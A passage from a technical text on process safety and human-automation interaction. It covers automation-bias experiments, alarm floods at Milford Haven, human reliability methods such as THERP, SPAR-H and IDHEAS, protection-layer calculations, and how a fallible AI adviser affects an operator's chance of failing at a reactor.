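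Skitka's group then tested possible remedies on 144 students. Of these, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. In each pair, a "pilot" did the tracking and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped with the monitoring and did multiplication problems in place of a real co-pilot's other duties. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

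Neither the second person nor the on-screen word "Verify" made a significant difference to either kind of error. Teaching students about the errors reduced the wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the events they missed. Students who were only told that they must check still followed an average of 3.31 wrong instructions. A safety analysis should therefore count a second crew member or an on-screen reminder as a safeguard only if there is evidence that it works in the actual workplace. The findings may not apply to real co-pilots, who have years of training and a defined duty to challenge the captain, because these students met in a laboratory and one of them was occupied with arithmetic.

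### More automation and harder recoveries

Both flight experiments used a fixed division of work. Designers also want to know whether people recover less well as the automation takes over more of the task. Researchers expect more automation to improve routine performance but worsen recovery, and call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies.

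Each study compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one of the four stages described earlier (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) or if it extended to a later stage. The group ranked each study's versions by degree of automation and again by the operators' results, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 when the order is identical, −1 when it is reversed and near 0 when there is no relation.

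| Measure | Studies | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when the operator had to resume the task by hand | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The pattern matches the lumberjack effect, although the workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. Because the method uses ranks, it shows the direction of an effect but not its size. A tau of −0.34 could correspond to a delay of one second or one minute, so an engineer cannot calculate from it how much time the reactor's technician would lose.

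The group separately analysed six experiments comparing automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also helps choose the action. In these, the figure for routine performance rose to +0.68 and the figure for manual recovery fell to −0.90. One explanation is that people stay more aware of the situation when they choose the actions themselves. Moving from EASA's level 1A to 1B can introduce this help with choosing, although the user keeps full authority at both levels. But the individual results imply that only two of the six experiments measured manual recovery, so the −0.90 figure is a reason to test a design carefully but doesn't establish a general rule.

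Jamieson and Skraaning found no such trade-off when they gave crews in a nuclear simulator different degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, so the experiment had not tested it. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed to close while the procedure system kept working. They also objected that the study measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important, not what the readings currently were, that it did not measure routine performance, and that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a difference. The crews' ratings of their own sense of being out of the loop fitted the lumberjack effect.

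The objection about the valve is the strongest. A computer that guides the technician through a blocked cooling line could well improve her response, but that would not show how she would respond if the computer guided her through the wrong procedure. The nuclear study is still useful evidence for the more favourable case, in which the plant fails but the computer support works. Wickens and colleagues conclude that whether the lumberjack effect applies to real workplaces is still an open question.

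### From students to trained crews

Students took part in 14 of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis. Such experiments can establish causes because, when researchers decide who gets an aid and keep everything else the same, a difference in errors must come from the aid or from chance. Researchers can also recruit enough participants and include enough failures to measure the difference.

These results don't give an error rate for a trained crew. The students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, but it would be wrong to assume that the reactor's technician has a 41 percent chance of missing a blocked cooling line. She knows the plant, has a written procedure and would suffer the consequences of an explosion, which suggests that she would do better than a student. However, the students' aid failed on 12 events in just over an hour. An industrial controller may work for years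 between failures, and that could make her less watchful than the students were.

In *Response to Kaber*, Jamieson and Skraaning go further, arguing that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers cannot deduce performance in one from data on the other. Taken strictly, this would also limit what researchers can learn about a refinery from a nuclear simulator. A more moderate position is to treat laboratory effects as hypotheses to test in each workplace.

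Experience does not fully protect people from complacency or bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in both experts and novices, and found that simple practice did not overcome it. As in the 1993 experiment, complacency arose when manual tasks competed with the automated task for attention. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. studied expert participants in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation, and reported that the results confirmed some of the laboratory findings. Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that wrong recommendations from decision software made radiologists at all levels of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

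Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most dials. They made some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, however, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so feeling accountable may have caused the checking, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, an organisation cannot count on making pilots feel accountable just by telling them that they are.

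Some of the pilots also remembered seeing signs confirming the automation's warning when no such signs had been present. This is a problem for safety management systems, which rely on reports from the people involved. An operator may honestly report that she checked the gauge and that it agreed with the warning when it did not, so an investigator needs the recorded data as well as her account.

### Nuisance alarms

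The reactor's technician does not have to watch the temperature continuously, because an alarm sounds at 145 °C. Automation gets an operator's attention mainly through alarms, which are meant to make up for weak monitoring. They do so only if the operator believes them and has time to respond.

A nuisance alarm is one that needs no action, because the condition is absent, harmless or already known to the operator. Even an accurate detector can produce mostly nuisance alarms if the condition is rare. Suppose a detector at the reactor checks for a loss of cooling once an hour. It catches 99 percent of real losses, which occur in one hour out of a thousand, and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of normal hours. In 10,000 hours, a little over a year, it will catch nearly all of the 10 real losses but also give about 100 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 11 will be genuine, so a technician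 who learns to doubt the alarm is responding sensibly to her experience. The engineer can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more real losses.

*The Organisational Precursors to Human Automation Interaction Issues in Safety-Critical Domains* (Rozzi, 2015) traces how organisations dealt with nuisance alerts from the Minimum Safe Altitude Warning, an alarm that warns air traffic controllers when an aircraft appears dangerously low. Rozzi examined the alarm's history in the United States from 1977 to 2006 and at two European air traffic service providers from 1990 to 2010, then refined his conclusions with a panel of 11 experts.

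In the United States, accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board saw the alarm as a way to resolve a hazard, while the Federal Aviation Administration, which ran the air traffic service, saw it as a way to direct the controller's attention. The difference affects what should happen after an alert. The investigators were concerned that controllers were not responding, so they asked for a sound that controllers could tell apart from the aircraft conflict alert, and for a rule requiring controllers to pass the warning to the pilot. Such a rule fits an alarm that is usually right, but if most alerts are a nuisance, it adds radio calls that pilots may in turn learn to ignore.

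Rozzi attributes such problems partly to management: what it assumed when it adopted the alarm, how well it can deal with problems in using the alarm, and how much control it has over the quality of the supplier's software. If a technician silences an alarm forty times a month, that is therefore evidence about the alarm's design and upkeep as well as her diligence. The plant could count silencings as it counts valve openings.

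### Alarm floods and the Milford Haven explosion

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. One fault in a plant disturbs the temperatures, flows and levels downstream, and each can set off its own alarm. The operator has to work out which fault started the alarms when she has the least time to do it.

Two widely used documents give target alarm rates for each operator. EEMUA 191, the guide of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, classes an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. It classes fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable. ISA-18.2, the standard of the International Society of Automation, gives similar figures, with about 150 alarms a day as acceptable and about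 300 as the most an operator can manage. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

An average alarm rate can hide a flood of alarms. A plant with 144 alarms a day meets the target of one every ten minutes, even if 100 of them come within 15 minutes. Alarm rates also count every alarm equally, although a technician can acknowledge an alarm for a stopped spare pump in seconds and may need several minutes to work out why a reactor is warming. Those assessing a plant's alarms therefore have to check the worst ten minutes as well as the average, and measure how long each response takes.

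The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 is the standard example. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes the sequence of events.

1. On a Sunday morning, an electrical storm disturbed several units and lightning started a fire. During the morning, the operators shut down every unit of the cracking plant except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.
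2. A valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, while the control system indicated that it was open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel.
3. The vessel filled up. The liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where the refinery burned off unwanted gas.
4. The flare system was not designed for so much liquid. A pipe at the outlet of a drum failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons.
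5. The cloud found a source of ignition about 110 metres away and exploded, some five hours after the disturbance began.

*Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire*, in the trade magazine Process Engineering, also reports that the failed pipe was corroded, that 26 people were injured and that rebuilding cost about £48 million. Few people were at work because it was a Sunday, and some workers had left a building minutes before the blast brought down its concrete ceiling.

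HSE's full investigation report of 1997 records that the two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or about one every five seconds for each of them. Several more would have arrived while an operator read one alarm, found the right display and judged the cause. HSE concluded in its summary that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

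Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion, because the operators would still have seen an indication that the valve was open. To recognise that the indication might be wrong, they needed to compare the flow into the vessel with the flow out, but HSE found that the control panel graphics did not give the necessary overview of the process. HSE also criticised poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The accident involved loss of situation awareness, but treating this as the personal failing of two operators would be misleading.

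The *Milford Haven incident summary* from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) recommends documenting the necessary operator response for each alarm and limiting the number of alarms to what the operator can effectively monitor. Documenting responses helps identify unnecessary alarms, because an alarm has no reason to sound if nobody can name a response to it. The summary also recommends a formal hazard analysis of all modifications, including emergency ones, and a critical high-level alarm on flare drums that promptly starts the removal of liquid. Unlike most alarms, this one does not depend on someone in the control room noticing it.

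### AI advice and explanations

Air traffic controllers have recently described similar effects. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers from South Africa, Europe, North America and elsewhere for a doctorate in aviation law, and summarised the results for allAfrica in August 2026. The findings included complacency, overreliance, declining manual skills and a heavier workload when the automation failed. Most controllers said that many of their systems did not work together and that they used unofficial workarounds, some of which had led to incidents such as aircraft flying too close to each other.

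The controllers said they did not trust AI to do their work, yet none of them knew how their own operations already used it. Distrust of AI in general gives little protection against a tool that a controller does not recognise as AI. A survey cannot measure how often controllers become complacent, because it relies on them noticing their own complacency. Hendrikse also points to a 69 percent rise in South African general aviation accidents in 2021–2022, but this is weak evidence about automation, because the pandemic disrupted flying the year before and many other things affect the accident rate of small aircraft.

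Explanations may not stop people from relying uncritically on AI, although designers often propose them for that purpose. If the conflict tool showed why it recommended a heading, the controller could judge the reasons as well as the result. But Skitka's students knew that the gauges in front of them were accurate and still followed most of the wrong instructions. More information on the screen would have helped only if they had looked at it. Reading an explanation also takes time, which the startled pilots in Kirwan's FOCUS trials did not have.

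An explanation must also help operators notice when the AI is wrong. A conflict tool that has dropped an aircraft from its projection can still explain clearly and accurately why its heading avoids all the others. A controller who reads that explanation may become more confident in a dangerous instruction. The radar display is a better check because it shows the missing aircraft and does not depend on the tool's analysis. A fair trial of explanations would therefore include cases in which the AI is wrong, and would measure whether operators reject its wrong advice as well as whether they accept its correct advice. Asking operators whether the explanations were helpful would not measure this.

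## Estimating how often the operator will fail to act

The team's rating of the clogged strainer included a guess about how often the technician would fail to act on an alarm. Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for turning that guess into a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion. Most of the methods come from nuclear power, where analysts need failure estimates for operators as well as for pumps and valves.

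The analyst first has to define the task with a start, an end and a test of success, because "the technician makes a mistake" is too vague to assign a probability to. For example, the technician has to open emergency cooling after the alarm sounds at 145 °C and before the temperature reaches 160 °C. Analysts call a failure to do this a human failure event.

### What THERP began

In 1983 Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published the final version of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The analyst divides a job into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, and draws them as a tree that branches into success and failure at each step. The analyst then assigns each step an error probability and combines these to estimate the chance that the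 whole job fails.

Suppose the reactor's technician has to notice the alarm, select the right valve and open it, and that her chances of failing at these steps are 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001 (all invented). She must complete all three steps to succeed, so her chance of failing is 1 − (0.99 × 0.997 × 0.999), or about 0.014. The engineer can also see from the breakdown that improving the alarm would help most. The handbook's second purpose is to help users make such findings by recognising equipment, procedures and practices that make errors more likely.

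### Diagnosis, action and the multipliers

THERP takes a lot of work because the analyst has to describe every step. SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory published in 2005 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), needs only two starting values, a nominal failure probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, down to the simple decision to act, and action covers simple operations such as pressing a button. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells analysts to include both parts unless they can justify leaving one out, because operators rarely act without first deciding something.

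The analyst then adjusts each value using multipliers for eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, training and experience, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty, and work processes such as shift handovers. A nominal condition has a multiplier of 1. Boring and Blackman explain that the multipliers mostly correspond to nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance, and that some factors can also improve performance beyond nominal. The table gives the main multipliers for four of the factors.

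| Factor | Condition | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Inadequate | Failure is certain | Failure is certain |
| Time | Barely adequate | 10 | 10 |
| Time | Extra | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stress | Extreme | 5 | 5 |
| Stress | High | 2 | 2 |
| Training and experience | Low | 10 | 3 |
| Training and experience | High | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interface | Missing or misleading | 50 | 50 |
| Interface | Poor | 10 | 10 |
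| Interface | Good | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Time" here means the time available compared with the time the task needs. Suppose the reactor takes ten minutes to heat from 145 °C to 160 °C. Whaley and colleagues advise first reserving enough time for the action, with a small margin, and giving the rest to diagnosis. Opening emergency cooling takes two minutes, which leaves eight. If the technician needs about five minutes to check the other readings and decide what is wrong, her time is nominal, and her chance of failure is 0.01 for diagnosis plus 0.001 for action, or 0.011. If she needs all eight, her time is barely adequate, so her chance of failing at diagnosis rises to 0.1 and the total to 0.101.

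Now suppose that she is also under high stress from several unexpected alarms, and that she has to search a badly designed screen for the cooling flow. The multipliers for diagnosis are 10, 2 and 10, which make 200, and 0.01 × 200 = 2. No probability can exceed 1, so SPAR-H has a correction for cases with several adverse factors. With *p* as the nominal probability and *M* as the product of the multipliers, the corrected value is

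*pM* / (*p*(*M* − 1) + 1).

This is the same as multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability. The nominal odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 200 gives 200 to 99, a probability of 200/299, or 0.67. Stress doubles the action value to 0.002, which hardly changes the total.

If the analyst uses the correction only when the plain product exceeds 1, as Whaley and colleagues describe, adding stress can lower the estimated chance of failure. Without the stress, the product is exactly 1, so the estimate is that the technician is certain to fail. Adding the stress pushes the product above 1, so the correction applies and lowers the estimate to 0.67. Correcting both cases avoids this, giving 0.50 without the stress and 0.67 with it.

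Estimates for the same technician and valve therefore range from 0.011 to 0.67, depending on three judgements about her circumstances. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one difficulty twice. For example, a complicated task also takes longer, so an analyst who raises the estimate for both complexity and time needs a reason to think that each would cause trouble on its own.

### What IDHEAS changes

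By the 2000s analysts had many methods, and the choice of method could affect the estimate. In 2006 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to propose either a single model or guidance on when to use each model. The staff chose a single model, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). A conference presentation lists its parts (NRC, 2021). The version for assessing events and plant conditions is IDHEAS-ECA.

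SPAR-H puts all thinking under diagnosis, whereas IDHEAS-ECA divides a task into five functions, which the NRC lists as detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and coordination between teams. At the reactor, a technician who doesn't hear the alarm fails at detection, while one who hears it and blames a faulty sensor fails at understanding. These failures need different remedies, since a louder alarm would help only with the first.

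IDHEAS-ECA also estimates the chance of running out of time separately from the chance of thinking or acting wrongly, so time is no longer one of eight multipliers. It mostly adds the effects of adverse conditions instead of multiplying them. If two conditions have weights of 5 and 4, multiplying them would make an error 20 times as likely. Under IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst adds the increases of 4 and 3 to the starting value of 1, which makes an error 8 times as likely.

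The NRC has collected human performance data to support these values, but mainly from simulators and other sources for conventional reactors. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, note that the data are relatively sparse for the conditions that more automation creates. They found eight publications from 2020 to 2025 that quantified human error in very small reactors. Only one used a formal human reliability analysis method, and it left out all the adjustments for working conditions.

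To see how much sparse data might matter, they fitted a simplified version of the model to artificial data with a similar structure to the NRC's. In three test cases, the high end of the range for the error probability (the 95th percentile) was 1.9 to 3.6 times the low end (the 5th percentile). The ratio could reach 5 to 10 when a condition had fewer than three data entries. These preliminary figures cover only the uncertainty in the model's numbers and assume that the analyst has described the operator's situation correctly.

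### Counting the operator as a protection layer

Chemical companies often use a simpler calculation called layer of protection analysis. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop an accident sequence by itself, independently of the cause and of the other safeguards. The team takes one cause and one outcome, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each layer fails when needed. It usually rounds the values to powers of ten. The calculation for the reactor, with invented values, looks like this.

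| Step in the sequence | Value | Frequency so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling fails | 0.1 a year | Once in 10 years |
| Operator fails to open emergency cooling | 0.1 | Once in 100 years |
| Trip fails to cut off the feed | 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Relief valve fails to protect the vessel | 0.01 | Once in 1,000,000 years |

The plant would have one uncontained runaway in a million years. Nobody can check such a figure by waiting, so the company compares it with a limit set in advance. If the limit for an accident that could kill several people is one in 100,000 years, the reactor passes with a factor of ten to spare, and that factor comes from the operator.

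A team may count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer only under certain conditions. The wording varies by company, but the conditions generally include the following.

- The alarm does not depend on the equipment whose failure started the sequence, or on equipment that another layer needs.
- Someone is always there to hear the alarm, and it is clear and reliable enough for that person to act on it.
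- A written procedure gives the response, and operators practise it.
- The operator has time to diagnose the problem and finish the response before it is too late to help. Many companies set a minimum, often ten minutes or more.
- The response is enough to stop the accident without help from another layer.
- The organisation tests the equipment and keeps records that an auditor can check.

An operator whose own mistake started the sequence does not normally count either, because the misunderstanding that caused it may persist when the alarm sounds.

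A company that is satisfied on all these points commonly uses 0.1 as the probability that the operator will fail to act. This is close to the 0.101 calculated with SPAR-H for a technician with barely adequate time. It is cautious for a technician with time to spare, whose figure was 0.011, and far too low for the stressed technician with the bad screen. The value is therefore only as reliable as the company's check that the conditions hold.

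At the reactor, an engineer checking the first condition finds that the alarm and the cooling controller use the same temperature sensor. If the sensor sticks at 140 °C, the controller has no reason to open the valve further as the reactor heats up, and the alarm stays silent. The technician could be alert and well trained and still have nothing to respond to. The team removes her credit and recalculates:

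0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or one runaway in 100,000 years.

The reactor now only just meets the limit. Removing all the credit for the operator is a cautious simplification, because the sensor does not cause every cooling failure. If it causes a fifth of them, the team can treat those as a separate sequence. Sensor failures then occur 0.02 times a year with no operator layer, and other failures occur 0.08 times a year with one. Together they give about 2.8 runaways in a million years. But if the trip also used the shared sensor, a sensor failure would disable the controller, the alarm and the trip, and leave only the relief valve. That sequence alone would lead to a runaway once in 5,000 years, and a second sensor would cost little compared with that risk.

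### When one failure makes the next more likely

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is correct only if the failure of one layer leaves the others as reliable as before. This is often untrue of people, since a technician who has misunderstood the plant once is more likely to misunderstand it again a few minutes later. THERP accounts for this with five levels of dependence between tasks. In the formulas, *k* is the chance of failing at the second task if the two are independent, and each formula gives the chance of failing at the second task after failing at the first.

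| Dependence | Formula | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each formula is a weighted average of *k* and 1, the probability of certain failure. The weight on certain failure is 5 percent for low dependence, about 14 percent for moderate and 50 percent for high. Suppose the technician fails to notice on her hourly check that the cooling valve is almost fully open. If this does not affect how she responds to the later alarm, she fails to respond to it with a probability of 0.1. If she is convinced that the cooling is fine, high dependence may be more realistic, and the probability is 0.55.

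Dependence matters most for people who are supposed to be very reliable, as the last column shows. An operator who would normally fail once in a thousand times fails about once in twenty even with low dependence. A second person who checks the first one's work can therefore add much less safety than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

To choose a level of dependence, an analyst using SPAR-H considers whether the same person or crew does both tasks, whether the tasks are close in time and place, and whether new cues appear between them. Whaley and colleagues add that these features make two failures dependent only if there is also a psychological link, usually a wrong understanding of the situation that lasts from one task to the next. Misleading feedback can create this misunderstanding, and so can anything that hides a fault's symptoms, as the controller hid those of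 the clogged strainer. New information from any source can break the link if it makes the operator reconsider.

Swain and Guttmann did not document a basis for the weights and recommended that others revise them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park (2026) have begun to test the weights in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. Their operators were students, who raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 percent. They used students because professionals rarely made errors on the simplified simulator.

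For each pair of actions, the researchers took the students who failed at the first action and compared their failure rate on the second with 0.001, the error rate assumed for independent actions. In the eight example pairs, the weight on certain failure ranged from 20 to 100 percent, always above THERP's value for moderate dependence. But each estimate relies on only one or two students who failed at both actions. The assumed error rate also looks low for these students, who failed at the first action of a pair in 6 to 33 percent of trials. In the pair with the lowest estimate, a fifth of the students who failed at the first action also failed at the second. If a fifth of all students would have failed at the second action regardless of how they did on the first, that pair shows no dependence. The results give good reason to doubt the old weights but are too preliminary to replace them.

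### An AI adviser that has already erred

THERP's formulas connect tasks that people do. The following example extends them to a machine's error only as an illustration, because no study has established that the formulas or the weights hold for this case.

The plant installs an AI adviser, a learned component that reads the sensors and suggests a cause for each alarm. One night the cooling fails, the alarm sounds at 145 °C, and the adviser wrongly attributes the alarm to a faulty sensor. Without the adviser, the probability that the technician fails to open emergency cooling would be 0.1. Her response now depends on how she works with the adviser.

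| How the technician works | Assumed dependence | Chance that she fails to act |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a separate gauge and forms a view before looking at the advice | Low | 0.145 |
| Reads the advice first, then checks the gauge | Moderate | 0.23 |
| Usually acts on the advice and seldom checks | High | 0.55 |
| Has no information except the adviser's | Complete | 1 |

The levels in the table are judgements, but the psychological link that Whaley and colleagues require is clear. The adviser gives the operator the wrong understanding at the start, and the operator keeps it until something contradicts it.

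The flight experiment by Skitka's group allows a rough check. Students missed 41 percent of the unannounced events with the aid and 3 percent without it. In THERP's terms, the weight on certain failure is (0.41 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.03), or about 39 percent, which is between moderate and high dependence. The result does not establish the level for a trained technician, but it makes low dependence hard to assume without evidence.

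A team would be wrong to list the adviser and the technician as separate protection layers. If each had a failure probability of 0.1 and they failed independently, both would fail in one of every hundred cooling failures. With high dependence, the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055, more than five times as high. The adviser also cannot open the valve, so the two count as one layer at most.

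The plant may still be better off with the adviser. Suppose that correct advice halves the technician's chance of failure to 0.05, while wrong advice raises it to 0.55. The adviser then improves her average performance as long as it is wrong in fewer than one in ten cooling failures. To check this, the engineer needs to know how often the adviser is wrong during real cooling failures, which are rare. Learned components seldom come with a usable figure, for reasons explained in a later section.

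### Comparing predictions with simulator crews

Two large studies tested how well human reliability analysis predicts the performance of real crews. The first, an international study, used a nuclear control room simulator at Halden in Norway. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) sets out its lessons. Teams of analysts predicted how crews would perform in two kinds of accident, a burst steam generator tube and a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. The organisers then compared the predictions with what licensed crews did. Forester, Lois and colleagues describe how the organisers compared the reasons for failure as well as the failure rates, so an analyst who predicted the right rate for the wrong reason did not get full credit.

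*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that the predictions and the experimental results spanned a factor of nearly a thousand. Analysts underestimated the difficulty of one accident scenario and overestimated that of another, so no single adjustment would correct the methods' predictions. The paper attributes much of the difference to the analysts' knowledge and experience, because the methods lacked clear guidance and analysts filled the gaps in their own ways.

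The second study used a simulator at a US nuclear plant and was designed to address the limitations of the first. The NRC reports significant agreement between the two studies' findings. If only one team uses a method, a poor prediction could be the fault of the method or of the team. In the second study, different teams therefore applied the same method, and *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) includes comparisons of their results. The NRC later made reducing the variation between analysts a stated goal for IDHEAS. To show that it has met this goal, the NRC would need several teams to analyse the same events independently.

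Simulator studies can test predictions of frequent failure much better than predictions of rare failure. If ten crews all succeed at a task, the true chance of failure could still be as high as about one in four, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ten successes are therefore consistent with an estimated failure probability of either 0.1 or 0.001. The studies are most informative about tasks that crews found hard, and about whether analysts could predict which tasks those would be.

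For the reactor, a thousandfold range might mean that one analyst gives the technician a failure probability of 0.001 and another gives her 1. The frequency of a runaway could then be anywhere from one in 100 million years to one in 100,000 years, the figure the team reached when it removed her credit. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, a plant that claims 0.1 for its operator can be too low by a factor of ten at most, while one that claims 0.001 can be too low by a factor of a thousand. This is a strong argument for the chemical industry's crude 0.1. The uncertainty in Radziszewski and Sakurahara's test cases is much smaller than the range in the international study, so more data on error rates will not help much unless analysts also learn to describe the operator's situation in the same way.

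### Whether human error can have a probability

Some critics reject any attempt to estimate the rate of "human error", arguing that it is not a stable, measurable quantity. Gursel, Madadi and colleagues (2024), in *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors*, note that the term has many definitions and that some scholars prefer "erroneous action", which describes what a person did without implying that it was the cause. The figures they collect vary accordingly. By one estimate, human actions cause 20 to 30 percent of system failures across all industries, and by another, human error directly or indirectly causes 70 to 90 percent of accidents in complex systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. An investigator could attribute the Milford Haven explosion to the operators, the maintenance department or whoever designed the displays.

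Whether an action is labelled an error can also depend on what happens next. A technician who waits two minutes to check whether the sensor is faulty is judged careful if it is faulty, but is judged to have made an error if it works, even though she did the same thing for the same reasons. If people adapt to their circumstances in this way, an error rate describes the circumstances as much as the person, and a figure from one control room may be of little use in another.

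Practitioners answer that they do not need a general theory of error. NRC training material defines human error as "unwanted actions (or inactions)" that depart from the expected and accepted course. For the reactor, the analyst asks only whether emergency cooling was open before 160 °C, regardless of who was to blame. SPAR-H's multipliers also adjust the estimate for the circumstances that drive performance, without assuming anything about the technician's character. A team that declines to estimate her failure probability still has to decide whether to rely on her. It in effect assumes that she always fails if it leaves her out of the calculation, or that she never fails if it trusts her completely.

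This reply works well for a defined response to a defined alarm, but less well as the situation becomes harder to describe in advance. The simulator studies support the critics to that extent, because experienced analysts given the same accident disagreed about how hard it would be to handle. The numbers are reasonable for comparing two designs or finding the condition that raises the risk most, but an exact figure such as 0.011 deserves much less trust.

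The calculation also covers only failures that somebody has thought of. Whaley and colleagues state that SPAR-H does not tell an analyst how to identify human failure events, and their guidance starts after the events have been identified. At the reactor, the team estimated the chance that the technician leaves emergency cooling shut. It did not consider that she might open it correctly, be misled by a sensor stuck at 140 °C into thinking the reactor was safe, and close the cooling too soon.

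## Analysing operator and machine as one control loop

Analysts need to know what an operator might do wrong before they can estimate how often she will fail. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed a method for finding what both people and machines might do wrong. It is based on her claim that accidents can come from interactions between parts that each work as specified.

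The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the landing of a Tupolev airliner in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft on the runway. They are dangerous in the air, so the Tupolev's software kept them locked until switches detected weight on the wheels. The aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind and the switches did not activate, so the reversers stayed locked. The pilots assumed that the reversers would deploy as usual and, with little runway left, applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment. The software had worked as its designers intended, and the pilots' action would have slowed the aircraft if the reversers had deployed.

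Older methods concentrate on failures. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. For the reactor, the runaway goes at the top. Below it, an AND gate joins "cooling fails", "operator does not open emergency cooling" and "trip does not cut off the feed", because all three must happen for the runaway to occur. Below "cooling fails", an OR gate joins a clogged strainer, a stuck valve and a stopped pump, because any one is enough. If the engineer has a probability for each event at the bottom, she can calculate the probability of the runaway.

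Leveson and Thomas argue that analysing parts separately works only if each part behaves the same way in the system as it does alone, and if feedback between the parts does not matter. Those conditions nearly hold for pumps and relief valves, but they did not hold in Moscow, where the effect of the pilots' throttle depended on whether the software had registered a landing.

### The four steps of STPA

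In Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst decides what to prevent, draws the system as a set of control loops, finds the commands that would be unsafe, and works out why a person or machine might give them. Each stage produces constraints, or rules that the design has to enforce.

Suppose the reactor's owner replaces the programmed cooling controller with a learned optimiser, trained on the plant's records to hold 140 °C with as little cooling water as possible. In automatic mode, the optimiser sets the cooling flow. In advisory mode, it recommends a flow and the operator sets the valve. The alarm, emergency cooling and trip stay the same, except that the alarm now has its own sensor.

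**Losses and hazards.** A loss is anything the people with a stake in the system refuse to accept, such as deaths, damage to the plant or lost production. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. The reactor has at least two hazards. The reaction may give off heat faster than the cooling can remove it, or the reactor may get so cold that unreacted liquid builds up, which can later react all at once. A stuck cooling valve is a cause, so it does not belong on the list of hazards. Naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. Reversing a hazard gives the first kind of constraint. For example, the cooling must always be able to remove heat as fast as the reaction gives it off.

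The analyst draws the control structure with each controller above whatever it controls. Commands go down and feedback comes up. The operator is at the top, the optimiser below her and the reactor at the bottom. The operator also has a direct link to the reactor.

| Link | Commands going down | Feedback coming up |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and optimiser | Target temperature; choice of mode | Current mode; one figure for the flow |
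| Optimiser and reactor | Cooling flow, in automatic mode | Reactor temperature; actual flow; temperature of the cooling water |
| Operator and reactor | Cooling flow, in advisory mode; emergency cooling | Reactor temperature; alarms |

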